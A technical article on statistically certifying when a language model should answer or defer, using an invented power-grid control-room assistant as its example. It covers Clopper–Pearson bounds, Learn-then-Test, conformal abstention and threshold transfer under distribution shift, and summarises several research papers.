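In the thousand invented overloads, the eight-of-ten rule produced 700 answers, of which 35, or 5 percent, were wrong. Its true selective risk could be higher, because another thousand overloads from the same source might have produced 45 errors. Engineers who compare several thresholds also tend to choose one whose measured error rate was low partly by chance.

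### Why the best-looking threshold is optimistic

A rule with a true selective risk of 2 percent has about a 13 percent chance of making no errors on 100 answered cases ($0.98^{100}$). If an engineer tests ten such rules, each on a separate set of 100 answered cases, there is about a three in four chance that at least one will make no errors.

Different thresholds tested on one calibration set share most of their cases, so their measured accuracies tend to be too high or too low together. This reduces the bias from choosing the threshold that scores best. But engineers also compare prompts, temperatures and models on the same cases, and each comparison is another chance to choose an option that scored well by luck.

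In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated exactly how far the error rate exceeds its target under one published rule for selecting a threshold. The rule sets the threshold at the most lenient score in the calibration set that gives at least one error fewer than the target allows. In their example, with 25 calibration cases and a 20 percent target, the error rate among answered cases is 20.8 percent. New cases in the example come from the same source as the calibration cases, so this small excess is due entirely to how the threshold is selected.

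### The test, step by step

A sound test allows for both chance and choice.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the model, prompt, temperature and number of samples. Also fix the highest acceptable selective risk $\alpha$, the permitted chance $\delta$ of certifying a bad threshold (often 5 percent), and a list of $K$ candidate thresholds.
2. Run the system on the calibration set. For each threshold, count the accepted cases $n$ and the errors $k$ among them.
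3. For each threshold, compute an upper bound on the true selective risk at confidence $1-\delta/K$.
4. Keep the thresholds whose bound is no higher than $\alpha$, and use the most lenient of them.
5. If none passes, certify none.

The usual choice in step 3 is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound. It is the error rate $u$ at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases would have only a small probability $\gamma$:

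$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\gamma.$$

Any higher rate would make so few errors even less likely. The value of $\gamma$ is $\delta$ for a single threshold and $\delta/K$ for $K$ thresholds, an adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. Each bound then fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$, and the engineer can choose any threshold that passes. Statistics software computes $u$ as the $1-\gamma$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

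Of the thousand overloads, 200 had eight or nine matching samples. Suppose that 100 had eight, with 15 errors, and 100 had nine, with 10 errors (these figures are also invented). The engineers chose three candidate thresholds in advance.

| Rule | Answered | Wrong | Measured risk | 95% bound, one threshold | 95% bound, corrected for three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
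| At least 9 of 10 agree | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| All 10 agree | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% |

With a 5 percent target, an engineer who looks only at the measured risk would choose the eight-of-ten rule. The uncorrected bound would allow the nine-of-ten rule, and the corrected bound allows only the ten-of-ten rule. With a 3 percent target, no rule passes, even though the ten-of-ten rule had a measured risk of 2 percent.

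A rule can fail the test because there is too little evidence or because the rule isn't good enough, so failing doesn't prove that it is unsafe. The engineers can collect more cases, accept a higher target error rate or leave the overloads to the operators. They should not repeat the test on new cases until the rule passes, because a rule with an error rate just above the target has up to a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and up to a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

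Agreement scores make it easy to list the candidate thresholds before anyone labels a case, because ten samples allow at most ten. Leaving out thresholds that nobody would use reduces the correction needed for testing several of them.

### How many labelled cases it takes

If a rule makes no errors on its accepted cases, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to $(1-u)^n=\gamma$. To show that the selective risk is below $\alpha$, the number of accepted cases must be at least

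$$n=\frac{\ln\gamma}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 labelled cases if the system makes no errors on them, and more if it makes any. Correcting for testing ten thresholds raises the number to 528, and correcting for a hundred raises it only to 757. A target of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 error-free cases, or 5,296 with the correction for ten thresholds.

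| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases to show risk below 1%, one threshold | Same, corrected for ten thresholds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 528 |
| 1 | 473 | 740 |
| 2 | 628 | 924 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,094 |

The 299 cases must all be ones the rule accepts, so a rule with 50 percent coverage needs about twice as many labelled cases. Even a rule with a true risk of 0.5 percent, half the target, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 accepted cases without an error, so engineers who collect exactly that many would usually fail to certify it.

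Emergencies may be too rare to provide this many cases. In an invented example, a utility has 40 serious overloads a year, and the assistant's samples agree on half of them. Collecting 299 accepted cases would take about 15 years, and collecting 2,995 would take about 150. After three years without an error, the utility could show only that the selective risk in serious overloads is below 4.9 percent.

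A utility could reach 299 cases sooner by adding routine overloads, but the certificate would then apply mostly to routine overloads. If it generated cases in a grid simulator, the certificate would cover only performance in the simulator. Copying cases doesn't help, because the bound holds only for independent cases. Ten slightly altered versions of one overload, or forty overloads from one storm, contain much less information than the same number of unrelated events. If a utility can't get enough independent emergencies, it should say that the risk in emergencies is unknown and leave those cases to operators.

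### Learn-then-Test

The procedure above is one form of Learn-then-Test (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a method designed for any existing model with an adjustable setting. For each setting, the engineer hypothesizes that the risk is above $\alpha$ and calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis. When the risk is the error rate among answered cases, this is the same as checking whether the Clopper–Pearson bound is below $\alpha$.

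The nine-of-ten rule made 20 errors in 600 answers. For a target error rate of 5 percent, the p-value is about 0.03, which is below 0.05 but above the corrected limit of $0.05/3$, or 0.017. The rule therefore fails the corrected test, as it did in the table.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe *fixed-sequence testing*, which avoids the correction. The engineer orders the thresholds before seeing the results, tests each in turn at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. For an agreement rule, the natural order is from strict to lenient. In the invented example, ten of ten passes with a bound of 3.4 percent, nine of ten passes with 4.8 percent, and eight of ten fails with 6.6 percent. The control room could use the nine-of-ten rule, with the same 95 percent confidence as before and 100 more answers per thousand overloads.

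This works because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. If testing continued after a failure, later bad thresholds could also pass, and the probability of certifying at least one could exceed $\delta$.

The sequence can also stop too early. Suppose the target error rate is 1 percent and the ten-of-ten rule accepts 200 cases without an error. The upper bound on its error rate is 1.5 percent, so the sequence ends there, even if the nine-of-ten rule would have passed with 400 accepted cases and no errors. Engineers should start with a threshold they expect to accept enough cases. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

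The Learn-then-Test guarantee holds for any model and any score, provided the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases. If the agreement score ranks cases badly, the test will certify few or no thresholds.

### An algorithm that doesn't match its theorem

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The method scores each answer by semantic entropy over ten samples and accepts it if the entropy is low enough. The paper's theorem is sound. It requires a list of $K$ thresholds fixed before anyone sees the results. The procedure then computes each bound with $\delta/K$ and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes.

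The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm printed in the paper, which tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold and computes each bound with the full $\delta$. The algorithm also keeps going after a threshold fails, so a later one that passes by luck can replace an earlier threshold.

They justify leaving out the correction by saying that they use fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure, and their algorithm doesn't. Unless scores are tied, it starts with a threshold that accepts a single case. Even if that case is right, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 95 percent, so a real fixed-sequence test would stop there and certify nothing. They acknowledge that strict theory requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance, and adopting one would solve the problem.

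This may matter little in practice. In most of the tests on seven open models, the average error rate stayed below the target. For example, with Qwen2.5-7B and a 10 percent target on multiple-choice questions, the system answered 76.6 percent of the test questions and got 9.2 percent of those wrong. But for Vicuna-13B with a 5 percent target, only 14 of 100 random splits of the data produced a threshold, and the average test error with those thresholds was 5.5 percent.

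Since the 100 splits reuse the same questions, this doesn't prove that the guarantee failed. Even for a correct procedure, the theorem only limits how often it certifies a bad threshold across all calibration sets, including those where it certifies none. That doesn't mean 95 percent of the certified thresholds are good. When almost no calibration sets lead to a certified threshold, the few thresholds that pass may have done so by luck.

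Dong and Shinnou also compared Clopper–Pearson with the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error rate. For Qwen2.5-7B with a 5 percent target, Hoeffding yielded no threshold in 89 of 100 splits, while Clopper–Pearson yielded one in every split. For a 1 percent target, Hoeffding requires 14,979 error-free cases, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson, so an engineer who picks Hoeffding for its simplicity may conclude that certification is impossible.

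### Moving beyond a safe threshold

Wang, Ye and colleagues propose a different remedy for the problem in their 25-case example. They first certify a fairly strict threshold, called the anchor, on separate labelled cases. They then use the calibration data to relax it by a limited amount.

The method scores each case by how it affects the target error rate. With a 20 percent target, a wrong answer scores $+0.8$, a right answer $-0.2$ and a deferral 0. One wrong answer therefore cancels four right ones, and the error rate among answered cases meets the target if the average score is zero or less. An anchor with an average well below zero has a reserve. In the more permissive of the method's two versions, the threshold can be relaxed only as far as this reserve would cover the extra answered cases if every one were wrong.

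With a 20 percent error target, the rule raised the share of multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-32B answered from 67.3 to 77.5 percent, while the error rate among its answers rose from 5.4 to 7.8 percent. Of the added answers, 23.4 percent were wrong, so the rule met its target overall only because the anchor's answers were so good. A control room that could accept at most 20 percent errors should have deferred the added cases, because the break-even rule requires judging them on their own.

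Another weakness of the newer method is that its guarantee only limits the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so the threshold a control room installs could still produce an error rate above the target. Learn-then-Test gives a guarantee for the installed threshold. In the paper's comparison, it also answered more questions in 51 of 60 settings and tied in three. For now, there is little reason to use the newer method for an agreement rule, especially since the experiments used token probabilities rather than agreement between samples.

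### Errors among all cases

All of these methods limit the error rate among answered cases. Others limit wrong automated answers as a share of all cases, including the deferred ones, which is a much easier target to meet. That share is coverage times selective risk, $\phi R$. A system that answers 20 percent of cases and gets 10 percent of those wrong has a rate of

$$0.20\times0.10=0.02,$$

or 2 percent of all cases. Out of 1,000 overloads, it answers 200 and makes 20 errors. Someone who reads "2 percent wrong automated answers" as the error rate of the proposals on the screen would be off by a factor of five.

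Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, certify this share using agreement. The model answers once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 0.9. It then judges how many of the ten match the first answer, and the system abstains if there are too few matches. If a threshold releases $w$ wrong answers on $n$ calibration cases, it qualifies when

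$$\frac{w+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The formula counts the next case as one more released wrong answer. The system uses the most lenient threshold that qualifies along with every stricter one. This approach, called conformal risk control, relies on stricter thresholds never releasing more wrong answers. The same formula can't certify the error rate among answered cases, because that rate can rise when a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

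In the thousand overloads, the eight-of-ten rule gives $36/1{,}001$, or 3.6 percent, so it meets a 4 percent target even though 5 percent of the answers it released were wrong. The same thing happened in the paper's test of Gemini Pro on questions about people's schedules, which used a 10 percent target and 3,200 calibration questions. A version that used the model's token probabilities instead of agreement deferred 21.9 percent of the questions and met the target by answering 8.4 percent of all questions wrongly, but about 10.8 percent of the answers it released were wrong. The agreement version deferred only 11.2 percent of the questions and answered 6.5 percent of them all wrongly.

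Conformal abstention can certify a 1 percent target with only 99 error-free cases because it guarantees the average error rate over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. The error rate for the set they did draw could be much higher. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a general inequality to convert the average into a 95 percent guarantee, but this only shows that the rate is below 20 percent. The average guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to arrive in any order, a slightly weaker assumption than independence.

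They also tested versions meant to hold with 95 percent confidence. With ten calibration questions and a 10 percent target, one version gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the test questions. Its own formula gives an upper bound of 34 percent on the error rate even if all ten calibration answers are right, so no threshold could qualify and the system should have deferred every question. The software apparently released answers anyway. Engineers should check what their own software does when no threshold passes, since an empty result can easily become a threshold of zero.

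Grading errors can undermine any of these certificates. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the schedule answers by hand, a common word-overlap score was wrong on 45 of them, and the model itself, which they had chosen as the grader, was wrong on four. They conclude that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, so a system that appears to meet a 5 percent target could have a true error rate as high as 10 percent.

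### A certificate that a useless system can pass

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, shows a weakness in certificates that limit only the share of all cases that get a wrong automated answer. The software sorts network security alerts by type of attack, either naming one attack technique or passing the alert to an analyst. A system that never names a technique meets any target for that share, and one that names a technique for 2 percent of alerts meets any target of 2 percent or higher even if it is wrong every time.

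One result came close to this. With a 5 percent target, Gemma-2 9B named the wrong technique for 3.6 percent of the alerts in one dataset and the right one for 6.3 percent. It met the target, but more than a third of the techniques it named were wrong, so an analyst who trusted those labels because of the certificate would have been misled.

Li solves this by also requiring a minimum coverage. If wrong automated answers make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all cases and coverage is at least $\rho$, then selective risk is at most $\alpha/\rho$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 5 percent and $\rho$ is 80 percent, selective risk is at most 6.25 percent. Coverage is easy to check because it requires no labels, only a count of how often the system answers.

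The measured rate of wrong automated answers stayed at or below the target in all five random splits for 65 of 72 combinations of model, dataset and target. Each calibration used 200 alerts. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets, so a single calibration can miss its target, as happened in at least one split for each of the other seven combinations.

### Sets of answers

A third kind of certificate applies to sets of answers. The software lists every action it can't rule out, and the certificate limits how often the list omits the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls such an omission miscoverage. A list of "close breaker 14, open breaker 9 or lower plant B" can contain the right action and still leave the operator unsure which one to take.

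Li's software builds such a set for each alert and acts only if the set contains exactly one technique. An automated answer is wrong only when the right technique is missing from the set. The right technique can also be missing from an empty set or one with several techniques, but those alerts go to an analyst. A limit on how often the right technique is missing therefore also limits wrong automated answers, which can be much rarer.

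| Target | Right technique missing from the set | Wrong automated answers | Alerts deferred |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 0% | 22.0% |

With Qwen-3 8B on one dataset, relaxing the target from 5 to 20 percent made the software defer many more alerts. A looser target lets the software leave more techniques out of each set, so on alerts where it had kept one technique, it often kept none and deferred the alert. A control room that relaxed such a target to get more proposals could end up with fewer.

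### Single cases, subgroups and severe errors

A certified selective risk of 1 percent is an average error rate over all the cases the system answers, and it applies only while new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. It doesn't mean that the particular proposal on an operator's screen has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the operator can see that a sensor has frozen, the average is almost no help in judging that proposal.

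A low average error rate can also hide a high one in a subgroup, such as the emergency cases in *Unanimously Wrong*. Suppose the assistant makes three errors in 1,000 accepted cases. The 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is 0.8 percent, which meets a 1 percent target. But if all three errors happened among 30 cases on storm nights, the assistant was wrong in 10 percent of those. Even with no errors, 30 storm cases would show only that the error rate in storms is below 9.5 percent, at the same confidence level. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent in each of five kinds of situation, with 95 percent confidence in all five together, would take at least 459 error-free accepted cases of each kind, or 2,295 in total.

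Severe errors should be counted separately, because every error within a certified 1 percent limit could be severe. Engineers can repeat the test counting only severe errors, but the tolerable rate is much lower. A utility that can tolerate one severe error in 10,000 answers would need 29,956 accepted cases without a severe error to pass.

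## Checking whether a benchmark threshold holds in deployment

A certified limit on selective risk is valid only if future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Cases from a public benchmark don't meet this condition for a control room, and even a utility's own past overloads stop meeting it once the grid changes. This difference is called *distribution shift*. Before using a threshold at a new site, an engineer needs to know which part of the risk calculation the shift changes.

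### Three rates behind the selective risk

Suppose the rule answers only when all samples agree. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy if it answered every case, $u_R$ the share of its right answers that are unanimous, and $u_W$ the share of its wrong answers that are unanimous. Coverage and selective risk are then

$$\phi = a\,u_R + (1-a)\,u_W, \qquad R = \frac{(1-a)\,u_W}{\phi}.$$

The ratio of wrong to right answers among those released is

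$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{1-a}{a}\times\frac{u_W}{u_R}.$$

The first factor depends only on how hard the cases are for the model, and the second on how well unanimity separates wrong answers from right ones. A shift can worsen either or both. All numbers in the next table are invented.

| Where the rule runs | Accuracy | Right answers unanimous | Wrong answers unanimous | Coverage | Selective risk |
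|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark | 90% | 80% | 20% | 74% | 2.7% |
| Site with harder cases | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% | 9.7% |
| Site with harder cases and more shared errors | 70% | 80% | 50% | 71% | 21.1% |
| Site with more scattered answers | 90% | 40% | 10% | 37% | 2.7% |

If only the cases get harder, selective risk more than triples, even though unanimity separates right from wrong answers as well as before. If half of the wrong answers also become unanimous, the risk is almost eight times the benchmark's, but coverage is only three points lower, so an engineer watching coverage would notice almost nothing. If 60 percent of the wrong answers were unanimous, coverage would again be exactly 74 percent, but the risk would be 24.3 percent.

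The last row shows the opposite: coverage halves but risk stays the same. Coverage indicates how much work operators receive, but it is a poor guide to the share of released answers that are wrong.

A large rise in unanimous errors is realistic, as the jump from MedQA to the expert-level MedXpertQA in *Unanimously Wrong* showed.

Estimating the three rates requires cases with known answers, including some that the rule deferred. Labels for the accepted cases are enough to measure selective risk, but not to determine why it rose. If accuracy fell and the unanimity rates didn't change, the site's cases are harder. If a larger share of the wrong answers is unanimous, engineers should look for a shared cause, such as an outdated grid diagram.

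### What differs between a benchmark and a site

| Difference | Control-room example | Quantity it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Two lines are out of service instead of one | Accuracy, and often both unanimity rates |
| A different mix of cases | More of the overloads happen in storms | The weight of each kind of case, while the rates within each kind stay the same |
| New kinds of case | A large battery has joined the grid | All three rates, which are unknown for these cases |
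| Missing correct options | The right action isn't on the model's list | Accuracy, which is zero on these cases, so every released answer is wrong |
| Wrong benchmark labels | The answer key follows an old diagram | The measured risk, while the true risk stays the same |
| A changed model, prompt or sampling setting | Someone lowers the temperature | Possibly all three rates, even on identical cases |

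A change in the mix of cases can raise the risk even if no single case becomes harder. As an invented example, suppose the assistant answers 80 percent of routine overloads and gets 1 percent of those answers wrong, while it answers 50 percent of storm cases and gets 20 percent of those answers wrong. If 10 percent of the benchmark cases are storm cases, coverage is 77 percent and selective risk is 2.2 percent. If half of the site's cases are storm cases, coverage is 65 percent and selective risk is 8.3 percent.

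Public benchmarks can have a very uneven mix of subjects. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) tested models that give a probability for each listed option in a single run. About two thirds of the questions with a single right answer were medical. For their largest decision-only model, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 2.5 percent over the whole benchmark, but 1.1 percent for medicine and 7.6 percent for law. A law firm that relied on the overall figure would expect about a third of the area it would get.

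Wrong labels can make the rule look worse or better than it is. Random mistakes in an answer key mostly make it look worse, because they turn right answers into apparent errors. Mistakes that match the model's own are more dangerous because they hide its errors. In the thousand invented overloads, ten of the 500 unanimous answers were wrong. If all ten came from an outdated breaker position and engineers had built the answer key from the same outdated data, they would have counted no errors. The 95 percent upper bound on selective risk would then be 0.6 percent, while the true figure was 2 percent.

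Changes to the model are easy to overlook because overall accuracy may stay the same. Yan and Guo found that merging and quantizing, two routine steps in preparing a model for release, changed the preferred option in 0.4 to 1.1 percent of cases without changing accuracy. Merging folds a small set of separately trained weights into the main model, and quantizing stores the weights at lower precision. A change of that size is harmless in many uses, but it could account for all the errors that a 1 percent target allows.

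A model that is better overall can be worse at a particular task. When Yan and Guo replaced a 2-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, the larger model corrected 14,317 wrong answers but introduced 8,640 new errors. Overall accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, but accuracy on questions about a product catalogue fell from 71.0 to 64.6 percent. A utility should therefore treat an upgraded model as a new system, however good its published scores are.

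### Certified thresholds under deliberate shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on one collection of questions and tested them on others that differed in known ways. Their scores come from the probabilities a model gives to a list of options rather than from agreement among repeated samples. Their error rates therefore can't be applied to an agreement rule, though such a rule has to cope with the same shifts.

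Two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on news topics, sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and school science. Each was trained in three separate runs with different random seeds. On new questions from these tasks, the larger model was right 91.4 percent of the time after training.

| Shift | Test | Accuracy of the larger model |
|---|---|---:|
| New subject | 77 kinds of banking request | 56.3% |
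| New subject | 20 topics of financial news on Twitter | 59.5% |
| New subject | General exam questions (MMLU) | 71.3% |
| Different mix | News topics with an imbalance ratio of 10 | 91.3% |
| Different mix | News topics with an imbalance ratio of 100 | 87.4% |
| New kinds of case | Requests of which half fit only "none of the above" | 86.2% |
| Changed list | Options in a different order | 89.9% |
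| Changed list | Options in different words | 89.8% |
| Changed list | An extra option nearly identical to another | 89.1% |
| Missing option | The correct option removed | 0% |

No error target can be met on the last test, so Saeed and colleagues left it out of the count. They ran the other nine on three trained versions of each model, which gave 27 tests per model. They set a target selective risk of 10 percent and used Learn-then-Test to certify the thresholds at 90 percent confidence. They certified them on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from two other collections, which were not used in the final tests.

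The study compared three methods for deciding when to answer. The first used the largest option probability as its score. The second used a formula, fitted to predict errors, that combines the largest probability, its lead over the next one, the entropy and the number of options. The third built a set of plausible options and answered only if the set contained exactly one.

| Method | Small model: tests over target | Coverage | Average risk | Larger model: tests over target | Coverage | Average risk |
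|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Largest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% |

The prediction sets did badly because their guarantee doesn't limit errors among the questions answered. The gap between the other two methods is more useful, because Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the largest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. An agreement threshold could have the same weakness if engineers test it on a list of five actions and then use it on a list of fifty.

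The average risks in the table don't show how often individual tests missed the target. With the learned score, risk on the small model averaged 6.4 percent, well below the 10 percent target, but exceeded the target in five of the 27 tests. A utility that moves a threshold to one control room is in the position of a single test, so it can't rely on the average.

Those 27 tests also share questions, so their results are not independent. The complete system, which added further signals and chose a threshold according to how familiar a case looked, missed the target four times on the small model and six times on the larger one. The larger model's three training runs used the same recipe, but one missed the target in five of its nine tests, another in one, and the third in none.

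The learned score wasn't always better. On Phi-4-mini, a model from another developer used without further training, the largest probability never missed the 10 percent target. A rule can also avoid misses by answering very few questions. At a 5 percent target, the complete system had no misses, but it answered none of the shifted questions on the small model and only 1.4 percent of them on the larger one.

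In a simulation of changing conditions, the banking requests and Twitter topics caused little trouble, even though accuracy fell most on them, because the learned score deferred them all. The exam questions did more harm. They resemble the familiar questions, and the models made confident mistakes on them. The small model answered 18.2 percent of them and got 27.3 percent of those wrong, while the larger one answered 66.5 percent and got 16.0 percent of those wrong. A control room should likewise expect more danger from an ordinary-looking overload on a changed grid than from an obviously strange event.

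Removing the correct option also led to many confident answers. The complete system deferred only 40 percent of these questions with the small model and 41 percent with the larger one. The larger model's figure varied from 14 to 72 percent between training runs. Under an agreement rule, all ten samples could similarly choose the least bad action from a list that omits the correct one.

### Which drift tests worked

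A drift test checks for changes in the stream of cases or answers and doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 in which a quarter, half or all of the questions came from a shifted collection. The next table shows how often three tests raised an alarm when all of the second 200 questions came from the shifted collection, with the small model's results first.

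| What the test watches | New subject | New kinds of case | Different mix | Changed list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance between each question and familiar ones | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |
| Largest option probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% |
| How often the model chooses each option | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% |

The last test compares the most recent 50 choices with their usual frequencies. If $O_i$ is the number of times the model chose option $i$ and $E_i$ the expected number, the test computes

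$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

In an invented example, 50 proposals from the control-room assistant normally include 25 to close a line, 15 to open a breaker and 10 to lower a plant's output, but the latest 50 include 10, 15 and 25. The statistic is $9 + 0 + 22.5 = 31.5$. By chance alone, it would exceed about 6 only one time in twenty. The distance test can't detect this change because each overload still looks like one the assistant has seen before.

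Counting proposals takes almost no effort and works with any agreement rule, but it is slow. When the mix of questions changed, the alarm came after about 36 questions on average. A control room with 40 serious overloads a year would take almost 11 months to see that many. False alarms also exceeded the 5 percent goal, occurring in 6 percent of unchanged streams for the small model and 10 percent for the larger one.

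Engineers should use alarms to decide where to collect labelled cases next, because an alarm doesn't mean that the risk has risen. In the experiment, the change of mix that only this test could detect did little harm, and the trained small model was more accurate on those questions than on the familiar ones (89 to 90 percent against 78.5). The risk can also rise without an alarm. Removing the right option from the list leaves the text of the question unchanged, so a test that compares texts can't detect it.

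### Experiments that moved a threshold or a score

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), using models that are now old. The models' own probabilities were overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. A separate error predictor did better, and training it on the model's answers about an unfamiliar subject helped, even when that subject differed from the one tested. Saeed and colleagues used the same idea when they fitted their learned score partly on two extra collections.

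When a risk-coverage curve worsens at a new site, either the cases are harder or the score ranks them less well. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, measures selective systems against an oracle, an ideal system that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. At accuracy $a$, the oracle makes no errors until it has answered every case the model gets right, so the area under its risk-coverage curve is

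$$(1-a) + a\ln a.$$

Anything above this comes from the ranking. Saeed and colleagues varied the number of options offered for the banking requests. Applying the formula to their figures for the small model separates the two causes. The results come from a single training run.

| Options | Accuracy | Area under the curve | Oracle's area | Excess from poor ranking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 81.2% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
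| 20 | 62.0% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 77 | 18.6% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

With more options, the model got more questions wrong, and its score became less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. A utility that saw only the drop in accuracy could look for a more accurate model. Fixing the score requires ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably, which calibration alone can't achieve, as Rabanser also concludes.

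Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) report a more encouraging result in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* Their system splits a long answer into single claims, has the model rate its confidence in each, and replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as a year instead of an exact date. Goren et al. set the thresholds on LongFact, which has questions from 38 subject areas, and tested them on FactScore, which consists of requests for biographies. Error rates on the biographies stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones, although the tradeoff between accuracy and specificity was less favourable than on LongFact.

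This was a real test because four of the five models had considerably worse risk-coverage curves on FactScore than on LongFact. However, it gives only limited support for applying an agreement threshold from one dataset to another. The published comparison averages the five models, so a model that stayed below the error limit could offset one that exceeded it. The same automatic checker judged both datasets against Wikipedia, so any systematic error it makes would affect both. The method's guarantee also limits wrong claims as a share of all the original claims, so selective risk, the share of retained claims that are wrong, could be higher.

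In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, while a model is still reasoning, whether its final answer will be right. The software stops the model when that prediction falls below a threshold. The share of questions stopped this way differed from the intended share by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

That check apparently used random splits of the same dataset, which makes the two groups of questions alike by design. The threshold is also a quantile. To abandon 30 percent of questions, an engineer finds the value below which 30 percent of the held-out predictions fall. This step doesn't use the answer key, so it sets how many questions the system abandons but doesn't limit the errors among the rest.

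In their results, accuracy at the same abstention rate differed widely between benchmarks. When the software abstained on 90 percent of questions, the model Phi-3 was right on 99 percent of the remaining grade-school problems in GSM8K, but on only 64 percent of the remaining competition problems in OlympiadBench.

They also tested the small network on whichever of these two datasets it had not been trained on. After training on GSM8K, it was almost as good at choosing which OlympiadBench problems to abandon as a network trained on OlympiadBench. The reverse direction worked slightly less well. A score can therefore still rank problems well on new data even when its error rate changes completely. If the ranking also holds in a control room, engineers can keep the score and only need to choose a new threshold.

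None of these experiments tested whether a threshold on agreement among repeated samples transfers. Their mixed results don't justify assuming either that it would or that it would fail.

### What each remedy assumes

**Local labelled cases** need the weakest assumption, that the site's next cases will resemble the ones engineers have labelled there. Yan and Guo recommend setting deferral thresholds on an application's own labelled data, even for the model that ranked its errors best. A threshold set on a small local sample can still miss its target. Saeed and colleagues trained their models further on several new subjects, then set a new threshold for each with 160 labelled questions. On the requests with a "none of the above" option, the larger model answered 67.0 percent and got 3.5 percent of those wrong. On the Twitter topics, it answered about 22 of 300 questions and got six wrong,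 against a target of 10 percent.

**Reweighting** weights each kind of benchmark case by how common it is at the site. In the storm example, it corrects the benchmark's 2.2 percent to 8.3 percent without new labels. It assumes that coverage and risk within each kind are the same in the benchmark and at the site, and that the benchmark contains every kind that will occur there. It can't correct for harder storms or a missing action.

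Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain, because a few cases count heavily. If case $i$ has weight $w_i$, the weighted cases carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. In a benchmark of 900 routine and 100 storm cases, giving both kinds equal importance means a weight of about 0.56 for each routine case and 5 for each storm case. The 1,000 cases are then worth about 360. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted cases without further adjustment. Saeed and colleagues leave correction for changed label frequencies to future work, so their tests give no evidence on how well it performs.

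**A threshold for each group** protects against a changing mix, since every group has to meet the target separately. The software must be able to identify a case's group before answering, and each group needs enough labelled cases. Saeed and colleagues grouped cases by their distance from familiar questions, which had little effect on the number of misses. Their method classified every question with its correct option removed as familiar. A control room would do better to group cases by facts that operators already record, such as a storm warning or the number of lines out of service. Any case that fits no tested group should go to an operator.

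A simpler rule did better on the same data. Saeed and colleagues calculated one threshold from familiar questions and another from their two extra collections, then applied the stricter one to every case. This reduced the misses to three of 27 on the small model and two of 27 on the larger one, but lowered the larger model's coverage from 60.1 to 52.7 percent. They found this rule only after looking at the results, so it needs a test on new data. It also relies on the extra collections being at least as difficult as the real shift.

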